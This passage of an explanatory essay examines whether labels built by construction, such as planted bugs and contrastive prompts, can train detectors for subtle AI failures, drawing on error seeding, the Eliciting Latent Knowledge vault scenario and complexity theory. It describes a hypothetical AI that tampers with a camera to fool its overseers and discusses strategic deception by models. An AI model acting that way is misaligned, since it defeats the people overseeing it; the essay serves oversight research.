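# Whether labels built by construction can supervise subtle failures that constructors cannot produce

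## What is a label by construction?

A label by construction is a label that the maker of an example knows from having built the example that way. A programmer who puts a bug into line 40 of working code knows, without inspecting the result, that it has a bug and where the bug is. The same method works on physics solutions, research reports and chatbot replies, and machine-learning researchers use it to make training data for models that find errors in other models' output. Engineers began planting faults in hardware in the 1970s to see whether their safeguards would respond, and software testers do the same to programs, a practice called error seeding.

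Nobody can plant a failure they are unable to produce, and some of the failures that matter most in overseeing AI systems may be of that kind: subtle deception, harm that unfolds over many steps, and errors that no human would recognise. One argument concludes that labels by construction therefore cannot train a model to catch such failures. That argument is easier to assess once we know why people build examples when real ones are so plentiful.

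### Judging finished work is slow and unreliable

A *detector* is any model trained to recognise a failure. It can be a critic that writes comments, a classifier that gives a score, or a probe that reads another model's internal activity. Training one usually means showing it many examples, each paired with the correct verdict, called a *label*, and adjusting the model until its own verdicts match the labels.

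Software can sometimes supply labels through a *checker*, a procedure that tests a finished output for some property. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews programs that compare a final answer with a reference, programs that run code against tests or check a formal proof, and language models that judge a response when given a reference. All of these checkers depend on a trusted answer key or test.

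An answer key can also miss errors in reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three leading language models write 237 step-by-step solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. In 24 of the solutions, the model reached the correct answer through reasoning that contained a real error, and an answer key would mark all 24 correct. The key itself also contained errors. Of 99 questions the team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or unphysical.

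When there is no key, someone has to read the work. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems step by step. Grading the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or about 15 minutes per step.

More money can speed up annotation, but it does less to reduce disagreement between annotators. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86 percent on whether there was an error anywhere, but only 43 percent on which step contained the first error. The sample is small, but the order of the three figures is what one would expect, since finding the first error means following the whole argument.

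Expert labels seem no more reliable in medicine. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither chose the answer in the key. The researchers had picked questions that a language model found hard, and some of the disagreement may reflect differences in medical practice rather than mistakes, since doctors trained mostly to British standards were answering American questions. But someone who only wants labels can't tell which disagreements are mistakes. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judging whether claims in AI news reporting were factual reached an agreement score of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

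In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports from their own fields. Among these they hid some claims whose status they already knew, most of which they had made by altering authentic sentences from the reports to introduce an error. The specialists got 60.8 percent of the hidden claims right. This evidence that expert judgement is unreliable therefore rests on labels by construction. Huang and colleagues explain that making these labels was practical because they only had to confirm that an alteration had introduced an error, and could skip the open-ended literature search that checking a claim normally takes.

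### Five lines of arithmetic

The *constructor* is the person, program or model that builds an example to have a chosen property. Suppose a school buys 12 notebooks at 4 pounds each, gets 25 percent off the notebooks, pays 5 pounds for delivery and hands over 50 pounds. The problem is to find how much change it gets. The table shows a correct solution and two spoiled copies.

| Line | Correct | Spoiled at line 2 | Spoiled at line 4 |
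| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Price of notebooks | 12 × 4 = 48 | 12 × 4 = 48 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 2. Discount | 25% of 48 = 12 | 25% of 48 = 14 | 25% of 48 = 12 |
| 3. Discounted price | 48 − 12 = 36 | 48 − 14 = 34 | 48 − 12 = 36 |
| 4. With delivery | 36 + 5 = 41 | 34 + 5 = 39 | 36 − 5 = 31 |
| 5. Change | 50 − 41 = 9 | 50 − 39 = 11 | 50 − 31 = 19 |

Each alteration is a *planted flaw*, which the constructor adds on purpose, recording where it is and what kind of flaw it is. The altered copies are *known-bad* examples, built to contain a given failure. The correct solution is a *known-good* example if the way it was made guarantees that it lacks the failure. Here, checking it with a calculator and rereading the question would be enough. A *natural failure* is one that arises without anyone asking for it, such as when a tired pupil writes 14 in line 2.

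After changing line 2, the constructor redid lines 3 to 5. If line 3 had still read 48 − 12 = 36, a detector could have caught the flaw from the mismatch between lines 2 and 3, without computing a quarter of 48. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) automates this for chains of symbolic reasoning. A program takes a verified chain, corrupts step *k*, recomputes everything after it, and checks that *k* is the first step to fail.

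The constructor is equally sure of both labels, but a detector can also learn different things from the two flaws. Checking the arithmetic is enough to find the first flaw but not the second, because 36 − 5 does equal 31. To find the second, a detector has to go back to the question and work out that a delivery charge increases the total.

If a solution is known to be valid, every error a critic alleges in it is a false alarm, so one such solution can yield any number of labelled false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses such labels to train a model that separates substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones.

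### Three recipes

The arithmetic example uses the most direct method, which is to corrupt a good output. Recchia and colleagues applied this method to 187 problems in mathematics, science, engineering and finance that came with expert-written solutions. They numbered the sentences as steps and prompted a version of GPT-4 to corrupt each solution and report which step it had changed, what the error was and what wrong answer resulted. They then reviewed everything by hand and kept 95 problems. Among the rest, some of the original solutions already contained mistakes, some were too terse to verify, and sometimes the model had failed to introduce a reasonable error. In four of the 95, the corrupted solution still reached the right answer by coincidence, so the label "this step is wrong" was true but "this answer is wrong" would have been false.

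For computer programs, the same team had GPT-4 insert a subtle bug into each program and kept only the programs that then failed the original tests. *StructReward* (2026) has a weaker guarantee. A strong language model rewrites one step of a solution that had reached the correct answer, and automatic checks discard the sample unless exactly one step changed. These checks confirm that the step is different, but whether it is now wrong depends on the rewriting model having followed its instructions. Humans can also introduce the errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), people planted bugs in code to train OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT.

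A constructor can also ask a model for a good version and a bad version instead of editing. *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) does this with pairs of prompts. Both prompts contain the same conversation, in which the assistant is due to reply. One adds a short note asking for a harmless reply and the other adds a note asking for a harmful one, with the wording otherwise as similar as possible. The same model answers both, and the reply to the "harmless" prompt goes into the training set as the better of the two, without any scoring. The pairs train a preference model to score replies, and its scores become the reward for training the assistant.

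The usual alternative was to generate two replies from one prompt and ask a language model which was better. Two such replies are often about equally good or equally bad, so the model's choice is mostly noise. In one example from Yang and colleagues, both replies helped a user smear someone, yet the scoring model scored one above the other by a wider margin than for most pairs.

They also tested keeping the contrasting pairs but having a model relabel them. When LLaMA-7B, a small model even in 2023, produced both the pairs and the new labels, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the constructed labels in 86 percent of harmlessness comparisons. LLaMA-7B could evidently produce a contrast that it was bad at recognising. With the larger LLaMA-30B, the figure fell to 55 percent, and on a story-outlining task the model trained on the new labels won 64 percent of the time. At least in this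 experiment, the advantage of constructing labels over judging the pairs shrank as the judge improved.

When a label is built by construction, the constructor knows for certain only which prompt produced which reply, and infers that one reply is better than the other. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that this inference can fail because models follow instructions imperfectly and generate text partly at random. Results from the preference models partly support the objection. The model trained on LLaMA-7B's pairs matched human verdicts on harmlessness 52.4 percent of the time, which is better than the 35.6 percent for the model trained on after-the-fact scores but barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

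Builders of safety classifiers, which screen what goes into or comes out of a chatbot, replace the short note with a long written list of rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) fixed such a list before generating any data. The list describes both the behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to allow, such as journalism and victim support, so that a generator can produce harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on classifiers for Anthropic's Claude models, also includes labels from a synthetic-data pipeline in its training data.

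The remaining recipe is *backward generation*, in which the constructor starts from an answer or label and builds a problem to match. For example, a constructor who picks the number 7 and writes 3*x* + 5 = 26 knows the equation's solution without solving it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this with prose in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They borrowed the idea from machine translation, where researchers had long paired human-written sentences with machine-made source sentences. They trained a model on 3,200 human-written pairs of instruction and response to predict the instruction from the response. They then had it write an instruction for each of 502,133 passages from the web, treating each passage as a good response.

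Unlike the equation, the prose comes with no guarantee, because a web passage may be a poor answer to any question and the invented question may not fit it. Training on the uncurated pairs brought no improvement, however many Li and colleagues added. Training helped once they had a model rate every pair and kept only the top-rated ones, which left 41,821, or about one in twelve. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), a later refinement, also includes a filtering step. Li and colleagues were training an assistant rather than a detector, but in both cases, labels that construction doesn't guarantee have to be judged afterwards.

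### What a constructed set needs

The labels have to be true, to begin with. They don't have to be perfect. *Checking the Checkers* gives a formula for automatic graders that fits constructed labels equally well. If a grader passes a share ρ⁺ of the incorrect responses and rejects a share ρ⁻ of the correct ones, and its slips depend on nothing else, then the training signal shrinks by the factor

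J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A process that mislabels 10 percent of the flawed examples and 20 percent of the sound ones keeps 70 percent of the signal, and a larger dataset can make up for much of the loss. But this assumes that the chance of a mislabel depends only on whether an example is flawed or sound, which is doubtful. If a constructor reliably produces crude flaws but fails to produce subtle ones, the false labels will be concentrated in the subtle cases, which a detector most needs to learn from.

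The flaws also have to be hard enough to be useful for training, which conflicts with keeping the labels true. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up examples near the boundary between good and bad to get more accurate labels. Paying experts can provide both. For another part of their collection, Recchia and colleagues hired experts, most of them with PhDs, to revise GPT-4's flawed science solutions until they might fool a non-expert with internet access. The experts changed 165 of 198 drafts. This is expensive and requires much of the reading that construction was meant to avoid.

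Finally, the examples have to resemble the failures that the detector will meet. Pandit and colleagues kept planted errors out of their benchmark because such errors may not represent the ones that models make, and Yeadon and colleagues did the same. The mismatch arises partly because isolated errors are easier to label. *StructReward* plants one error per solution because natural wrong solutions may contain several that interact. To make planted errors more realistic, Huang and colleagues catalogued the types of error found in a pilot study of real model failures and planted errors of those types. This works for failures that someone has already found and described.

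Getting two of the three properties (certain labels, subtlety and realism) is manageable. Crude errors copied from a catalogue are realistic and have certain labels, but they teach little. Experts can write subtle flaws with certain labels, but these may look nothing like what a model would do by itself. A strong model's raw output contains subtle, realistic failures, but nobody can label them with confidence. It is much less clear whether all three properties can hold at once, especially for a failure that no constructor knows how to produce.

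## Why might constructors be unable to label failures they cannot produce?

The doubt about labels by construction comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. A constructed label is reliable only if the constructor can make the property occur and know that it did.
2. Constructors cannot do this for the failures that matter most, such as subtle deception, harm that unfolds over many steps, and errors no human would recognise.
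3. A detector learns only what its labelled examples show.

So constructed labels cannot supervise those failures.

This numbered argument is a reconstruction. People working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, have put forward its parts since at least 2016, usually while discussing something else. The closest version of the whole argument seems to be in a 2021 report on one special case, a security system that might tamper with its own camera.

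Premise 1 is close to a definition, though "know" can mean less than certainty here, because training can tolerate a few wrong labels. Someone who flips a random sign in a long derivation might know that 19 in 20 such changes break it, without knowing whether this one did. But they must have measured that rate on derivations they could check, and it may be different for derivations they can't.

### Where the premises come from

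The oldest strand is *adversarial training*, in which an opponent searches for situations where a model fails and developers train the model on them. Paul Christiano described this as a game in *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016). An agent and an adversary take turns, and the adversary acts as the environment. If the record of a game is catastrophic, it goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and the games start again. The agent faces the real world only after a set number of games without a catastrophe.

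A separate judge decides what counts as catastrophic, so these are not labels by construction. But the adversary still has to produce the failure, and Christiano could only hope that if the adversary failed to produce a catastrophe, the real environment would too. Searching every possible environment would remove this uncertainty but take exponential time. He thought the approach had serious problems and could not work alone. He also noted that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. His discussion already contains both halves of premise 2, since the adversary may be unable to make the failure occur and the judge may be unable to recognize it.

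An adversary sometimes knows exactly what input it is looking for and still can't build it. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to find the factors of an enormous number. Anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying, but nobody can produce one, so no tester can write the input that triggers the failure. The reverse problem arises with an error in a proof that anyone could introduce but no one could confirm.

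One way around the problem is to stop requiring the adversary to produce a concrete input on which the model fails. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed Adversarial Training for Inner Alignment* takes up Christiano's suggestion that the adversary could offer a "pseudo-input" instead. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of failure from a model's internal structure, without finding a failing input. Suppose an alarm goes off only when a model's output is extreme in 20 directions at once, and the internal feature behind each direction is active 1 time in 100. If the features are independent, the chance of an alarm is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

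When the organisation published the proposal, its methods had not beaten baselines that deliberately sample rare cases more often and then correct for the oversampling. The proposal removes the need to produce a failing input, but confirming a failure still requires an alarm that detects catastrophes. If the alarm is a weaker, trusted model, there may be catastrophic actions it cannot detect.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) comes closest to stating the whole argument. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences may look good because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The prediction model must in some sense represent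 the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video. So the researchers would like to train a *reporter*, an addition to the model that uses its internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that there is no way to generate reliable training data for complicated action sequences, because human evaluators would often give the wrong answer. This is premise 2 applied to a single failure. The failure is easy to describe, since everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing from a room, but people lack a supply of sophisticated thefts with correct labels.

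People could instead train the reporter on simple cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. But two different reporters would get every simple case right and so have the same training loss. A *direct translator* answers using the prediction model's information about the room. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would give, so when a theft looks fine on camera, it reports that the diamond is safe. If the evaluators mislabel a training case, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake.

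This supports a weaker claim than premise 3. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, at first sight, that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. They reject the method because they want one that works in the worst case, and a single believable bad reporter is enough to show that this one might not.

Premise 3 is defensible if it means that labels cannot distinguish between rules that agree on every labelled example. If *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) for every training example *x*, the two rules have equal loss, and something other than the labels determines which one the detector learns. Training might favour simpler rules, or rules close to what the model could already do. Read literally, the premise is false, since a detector that recognised only its own training examples would be useless.

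In the notebook problem, someone might train a detector only on slips like "25% of 48 = 14". The rules "recompute every line" and "work out whether this answers the question" would agree on every training example but disagree on the solution that subtracts the delivery charge. With premise 3 weakened in this way, the conclusion is that constructed labels alone give no assurance that a detector will catch failures nobody can construct, though it may still catch them.

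Christiano and colleagues also considered construction as the remedy. A trusted person would operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label their own tampering. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a human could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. The operator's label correctly records the tampering that the observer missed, so training on it penalizes a reporter that merely imitates observers.

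But a reporter that looked for signs of all 100 weaknesses would score perfectly, and it could still miss an attack that no human would have thought of. One example is an attack that corrupts computer memory through a property of transistors that humans don't understand, under conditions that look innocuous. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, which would let the operator plant a wider range of attacks. But there would still be attacks the operator couldn't plant if teaching people everything the vault's model has learned took far more computation than training the model did.

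### Four meanings of "cannot produce"

Some constructors lack the skill to produce subtle failures. Someone who knows little chemistry, for example, will struggle to write an error that fools chemists. A highly capable model might produce failures that no human could, but the label would then rest on the model's account of what it did, which is poor evidence if people are building the detector because they don't trust such models. In 2016, Christiano proposed addressing the same problem for judges with a team of humans and AI systems that together are more competent than the system in training. Constructors would presumably need something similar.

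Other constructors have the skill to make a subtle change but cannot confirm that it causes a failure. Suppose a mathematician weakens an inequality on page 12 of a 40-page proof. The proof may now fail, or the later pages may never have needed the stronger inequality. Making the change takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it matters could take as long as refereeing the paper. If the proof is beyond human understanding, people may never find out.

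A constructor may also produce only an unrepresentative version of a failure. Putting tape over the vault's camera is correctly labelled "tampering", but a detector trained on such examples may learn to detect tape rather than tampering in general. The constructor has met the demand in premise 1, and the damage comes from how the detector generalises. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove under a standard assumption that, for some computational problems, any efficient generator of labelled examples draws from an easier sub-problem.

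Finally, a constructor may produce the behaviour without its cause. An actor who speaks a false line on stage is not trying to mislead the audience, and a model told to play a liar may not be trying to mislead anyone either. Partly for this reason, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in another to bring about some outcome.

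The table applies each meaning to the three failures in premise 2.

| What the constructor cannot do | Subtle deception | Harm over many steps | Errors no human would recognise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lacks the skill | Partly a problem: people can mislead each other, but perhaps not as skilfully as a stronger model could | Partly a problem: someone has to plan a long series of actions that each look reasonable | Often not a problem: a blind change to a difficult proof may be enough |
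| Cannot confirm success | Whether a statement is false may be easy to check, but whether the model meant to mislead is not | The damage may come late, or depend on events outside the example | The main obstacle: by definition, nobody can inspect the result and see the error |
| Produces only an unrepresentative version | Staged lies may be cruder than real ones, or share telltale wording | Simulated episodes may be short, with obvious sabotage | Planted errors may be of kinds that humans already know |
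| Produces the behaviour without its cause | The main obstacle, if the detector is supposed to find intent | Matters for finding a saboteur, but not for finding damage | Rarely matters: an invalid step is invalid whoever wrote it |

These differences matter when someone offers evidence against the argument. If an experiment showed that programmers can plant bugs they could not have found in someone else's code, that would be good evidence that planting takes less skill than finding, at least for code. It would not be evidence about whether a model playing a liar has the same internal activity as a model that is really trying to deceive its developers. It also would not help with a proof too advanced for anyone to check after changing it.

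The detector's input also matters. A classifier that sees only a finished message can learn to flag false statements regardless of what produced them. A probe that reads internal activity might be meant to detect the intention behind a statement, but if the training examples contain no such intention, the probe has to learn something else.

Of the three kinds of failure, harm over many steps is the one where the obstacle depends most on the setting. A constructor who has planned every step in a simulated company has the skill to produce the harm and can confirm it, because the simulation shows the payroll system failing in month six. But it is doubtful whether a simulation simple enough to have known consequences resembles the places where such harm would occur. A real organisation is a realistic setting, but the constructor would have to be willing to cause the loss and may never learn whether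 the action caused it.

### Good examples are harder to guarantee

A constructor can make an example flawed by planting one flaw, and can justify the label by pointing to that flaw. To make a sound example, the constructor has to rule out every flaw, including any that nobody can recognise. The constructor has no comparable way to show that no flaws remain, unless a calculator or formal proof checker can check the whole property.

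Labeling by construction can put false "sound" labels in the training data. Suppose 10 of 100 model-written proofs contain an error that no human can see. A constructor labels all 100 originals "sound", plants an obvious flaw in a copy of each, and labels the copies "flawed". Every "flawed" label is true, but 10 of the "sound" labels are false because those originals already contained an error.

Ten of the 200 labels are wrong, and they do more harm than the formula for noisy graders suggests, because the formula assumes evenly spread mistakes and these all fall on hidden flaws. Of the 110 proofs that contain a flaw, 10 are labeled "sound", and none of the 90 sound proofs is labeled "flawed". The formula therefore gives J = 1 − 10/110 − 0, or about 0.91, which suggests that 91 percent of the training signal survives. However, hidden flaws appear equally often in the originals and the copies,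 so they carry no information about the label. Whenever a hidden flaw is the only flaw in a proof, the label is "sound", so a detector that had somehow learned to notice hidden flaws would be penalized for using that ability. A larger dataset made in the same way would only train the detector further to ignore them.

The same thing can happen when training penalises critics for false alarms on solutions assumed to be valid. If such a solution contains a hidden flaw, training also penalises a critic that correctly identifies it.

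Constructors can reduce the damage by making narrower claims. A calculator can verify that a solution contains no arithmetic slip, but it may not be able to verify that the solution is correct. Constructors can also label pairs instead of single examples. If the planted change did harm, the altered copy is worse than the original, even when both contain the same hidden flaw. A detector trained only on such comparisons isn't taught that hidden flaws are fine, but it doesn't learn to find them either.

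Good examples can also come from a source that is incapable of the failure. An AI too weak to devise a subtle attack on the vault will rarely produce one by accident, so people can be fairly confident that a run is good if nothing obvious went wrong. But if all the good examples come from a weak model and all the bad ones from a strong model, the detector may learn only to tell the models apart.

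Smith and colleagues point out that if developers called a model honest whenever its written reasoning contained no plan to deceive, they would label all unverbalised deception as benign.

### Where the replies meet the argument

Supporters of planting dispute the idea that producing a flaw takes the skill needed to find one. The person who removed a condition from page 12 has *privileged information*, meaning knowledge about the example that the detector lacks. They can label the flaw without having to search for it as a reader would, just as the vault operator can label an attack that other people of similar intelligence would miss. This argument weakens premise 2 when the obstacle is skill. It weakens the premise less when nobody can tell whether removing the condition made the proof invalid, or when the detector is supposed to find an intention that the constructor cannot plant.

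Sampling removes the need to produce failures on demand. Someone runs a model many times, checks the outputs, and keeps the failures as training examples. This reply is compatible with all three premises, because the labels come from checking rather than construction, so the limits of constructed labels matter less. But sampling works only if the failure occurs often enough to collect and a human or checker can recognise it. A subtle bug that makes a program fail its tests meets both conditions. If neither a human nor a checker can recognise an error, nobody can collect it, however often it occurs.

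Composition challenges premise 2 more directly. A constructor who cannot invent a subtle failure in one go might be able to assemble it from simple flaws, each easy to plant and confirm. The resulting labels are reliable only if the label of the whole follows from what the constructor knows about the parts. Sometimes it does. If the constructor plants two wrong entries in a table, the table has two wrong entries. But two errors in a calculation can cancel, and ten individually permissible actions can add up to a theft. In those cases the constructor needs to know how the parts interact, which may be the knowledge they lacked in the first place.

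Those who rely on transfer can accept that no constructor can produce the important failures. They deny premise 3, and expect a detector trained on flaws that people can plant to catch flaws that people can't. The human simulator shows that transfer could fail, but how often it does is a question for experiment. Researchers can't directly measure success on failures nobody can label, because that would require labels for them. They therefore use stand-ins, such as problems whose answers they know but keep out of the training data, and the results are only as good as the stand-ins' resemblance to the real failures.

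## Does complexity theory show that constructed examples miss the hard cases?

The theorem by Yehuda and colleagues about generators and easier sub-problems gives some mathematical support to the worry that constructors produce only unrepresentative versions of a failure. If it applied to deception or sabotage, it would do much to settle the argument about constructed labels. Whether it applies depends on what "easier" means in complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

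### Answers that come with a proof

The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions, called clauses, can all hold at once when each variable in them is either true or false. For example, the clauses "*a* or *b*", "*a* or not *b*" and "not *a* or *c*" can all hold at once, because setting *a* and *c* to true satisfies all three.

With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every list of clauses. But anyone can check a proposed setting by reading through the clauses once. A setting that works is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a program confirm an answer quickly. "Quickly" here means in *polynomial time*, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube.

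NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. SAT is in NP but probably not in coNP, because showing that no setting works means ruling out all of them, and nobody has found a short way to do this for every list. It is easy for some lists. Any list containing the clauses "*a* or *b*", "*a* or not *b*", "not *a* or *b*" and "not *a* or not *b*" is unsatisfiable, because together they exclude every combination of *a* and *b*.

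SAT is also *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If any NP-hard problem were in coNP, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, though nobody has proved it. Problems in both classes, written NP ∩ coNP, have a certificate for every answer, whether yes or no, and constructed examples also have this property.

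### The random bits are the certificate

A generator here is a program that reads random bits and prints an example with its label. Yehuda and colleagues assume that it runs in polynomial time and never prints a false label. Their proof, applied to SAT, goes as follows.

1. Suppose the generator reads a string of random bits *r* and prints a list of clauses *x* with the label "no".
2. Anyone who doubts the label can run the generator again on *r* and get *x* and "no" again. Since the generator never prints a false label, this proves that *x* is unsatisfiable.
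3. The generator runs in polynomial time, so *r* can't be very long and the rerun is fast. That makes *r* a certificate for the "no".
4. The same reasoning gives a certificate for every "yes". The examples that the generator can print therefore form a sub-problem in NP ∩ coNP.
5. If the generator could print every possible list of clauses, SAT itself would be in NP ∩ coNP, and NP would equal coNP. So unless the two classes are equal, the generator misses some lists.

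The proof makes no assumption about how the generator works. The generator could plant flaws, combine simple examples or run a neural network, and the record of its random choices would still certify the label.

Osamu Watanabe had found a related limit while looking for ways to test algorithms on random problems with known answers. According to *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (1999), he showed that for some search problems in NP, nobody can generate such tests unless two classes of exponential-time problems are the same. The limit disappears if the generator can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that instantly answers any NP question.

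The examples that a generator can produce may be much easier than the problem as a whole. Yehuda and colleagues construct a problem for which every efficient generator yields data that a detector can classify by reading the first bit. A cruder example, not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen. Each bit string that ends in 0 has its first bit as its label, and each string that ends in 1 has a label permanently fixed by its own coin toss. No program can predict the tosses, so a program that never prints a false label will, with probability 1, print only finitely many strings that end in 1. Almost all of its output follows the first-bit rule. A detector that had learned this rule would pass nearly any test drawn from such output, but would do no better than chance on strings that end in 1, which are half of the problem.

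### High accuracy on the generator's own data

Yehuda and colleagues also ran an experiment on *conjunctive query containment*, the problem of deciding whether one database query returns only results that a second query would also return, whatever the database holds. For example, "customers in Leeds who have ordered tea" is contained in "customers who have ordered something". The problem is NP-hard for long queries.

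They sampled problems from the region where the answer shifts from mostly yes to mostly no, and labelled them with Vampire, an automated theorem prover. They then made more labelled examples with transformations that preserve the label. For example, adding a condition to the narrower query would preserve the label, since customers in Leeds who have ordered tea and are over 60 have still ordered something. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes its input piece by piece, on millions of examples. The table gives the accuracy that Yehuda and colleagues reported on three test sets.

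| Test set | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Made by the same generator | 94.2% |
| ALL-CQC, labelled independently | 80.4% |
| μ(10,8), labelled independently | 64.7% |

Accuracy was 13.8 percentage points lower on ALL-CQC and 29.5 points lower on μ(10,8) than on the generator's own data. Testing only on the generator's own data would have suggested that the model had nearly solved the problem.

The experiment illustrates a danger in testing detectors on constructed data, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. Accuracy often falls when test examples differ from training examples, which can be explained without complexity theory. The theorem also gives no estimate of how large the fall should be. Researchers had labels for both independent sets, so the experiment did not test examples that nobody could label.

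### The missing examples are the sound ones

The contradiction in step 5 comes entirely from the "no" answers, because the "yes" answers to a SAT problem have certificates. A generator can pick a setting at random and then write clauses that the setting satisfies. This process can produce any satisfiable list of clauses, since at least one setting satisfies each such list. The only lists that a SAT generator is bound to miss are therefore unsatisfiable.

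Suppose the question is whether some input makes a program crash within a minute. A crashing input proves that the answer is yes, while a no means that every possible input is safe. A generator can therefore cover the known-bad programs completely, and the gaps must be among the known-good ones. More generally, if anyone can verify a flaw once it is pointed out, the theorem limits only the supply of sound examples.

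This is close to the reverse of the original worry, which was about failures that nobody can produce. It fits the observation that soundness is harder to guarantee than a flaw, and it suggests that a detector might raise false alarms on sound work unlike any it was trained on. But even a generator that can print every flawed program might still print the subtle ones so rarely that they never appear in training.

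The proof shows that a generator misses some examples, but it puts no lower limit on their share. They could be a vanishingly small fraction that nobody would ever encounter. Cook and Mitchell (1997) observed that SAT seems intractable in the worst case even though people easily solve many instances in practice.

The theorem also describes what happens as problems grow without limit. At any fixed size, a generator could in principle store a table of all the answers, and at moderate sizes solvers make the table unnecessary. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) reports that CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, takes about four seconds to provide one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable list with 250 variables.

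### An easier problem can still be out of reach

In the theorem, "easier" means only that the sub-problem is in NP ∩ coNP. Some problems in that class are hard enough that people use them to protect secrets.

Factoring is the best-known example. Suppose a constructor multiplies the primes 7,919 and 7,927 to get 62,773,913. This takes a minute by hand, but someone who sees only the product might have to try about a thousand primes before finding the factors. If the primes have 300 digits each, multiplying them takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications plus some adding, which a computer does almost instantly. No published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time.

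A constructor who multiplies two primes can label the product by whether the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3. For 62,773,913, which is 7,919 × 7,927, the label is no because 7,919 ends in 9. The two primes prove the answer whether it is yes or no, so the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, as the theorem requires. The constructor can make millions of examples without mislabelling any, but as far as anyone knows, no efficient detector could learn to answer the question for large products. Backward generation relies on the same asymmetry when someone differentiates a function to get an integral they already know how to solve.

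Cryptographers studied such generators in the 1980s. Abadi, Allender and colleagues, in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, called a generator of problems and their certificates "invulnerable" if an efficient adversary who sees only a problem often fails to find any certificate for it. One use was proving identity. A user publishes a list of clauses and keeps a satisfying setting secret, so an impostor would have to find a setting that works. *On Generating Hard Instances of Problems in NP* describes a particular generator that is secure if any generator is.

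The factoring example assumes that some operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse, as does most cryptography in use today. This assumption may be false. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) summarises a survey in which Russell Impagliazzo described five ways that complexity theory might turn out. The assumption fails in one of them, Pessiland, where people can easily create hard problems but cannot create hard problems whose solutions they know. Lecture slides from the University of Washington illustrate this with the young mathematician Gauss and his teacher Büttner, who wants to embarrass him. In Pessiland, Büttner can set a problem that Gauss can't solve, but he can't solve it either.

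### Planting leaves traces in SAT problems

Even if hard problems with known solutions exist, a simple method of planting solutions may not produce them. Jia, Moore and Strain explain in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* why the obvious method for SAT gives easy problems. The constructor picks a hidden setting of the variables, then chooses random clauses from those that the setting satisfies. A clause on three variables can have eight patterns of "true" and "not true", and the hidden setting satisfies seven of them. Of the 21 entries in those seven patterns, 12 agree with the hidden setting. So if *a* is true in the hidden setting, "*a*" tends to appear more often than "not *a*", and counting appearances reveals much of the answer.

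Jia and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to cancel this bias by hiding two opposite settings in the same problem. This removed the trace that the constructors knew about, and the resulting problems seemed as hard as random ones for one family of solvers. But WalkSAT, a solver that works differently, could still solve them in polynomial time.

Unsatisfiable examples don't have to contain a planted contradiction if the constructor accepts a tiny chance of error. Suppose someone writes 10,000 random three-variable clauses about 1,000 variables. Any given setting violates a random clause with probability 1/8, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, so the probability that at least one setting satisfies every clause is at most

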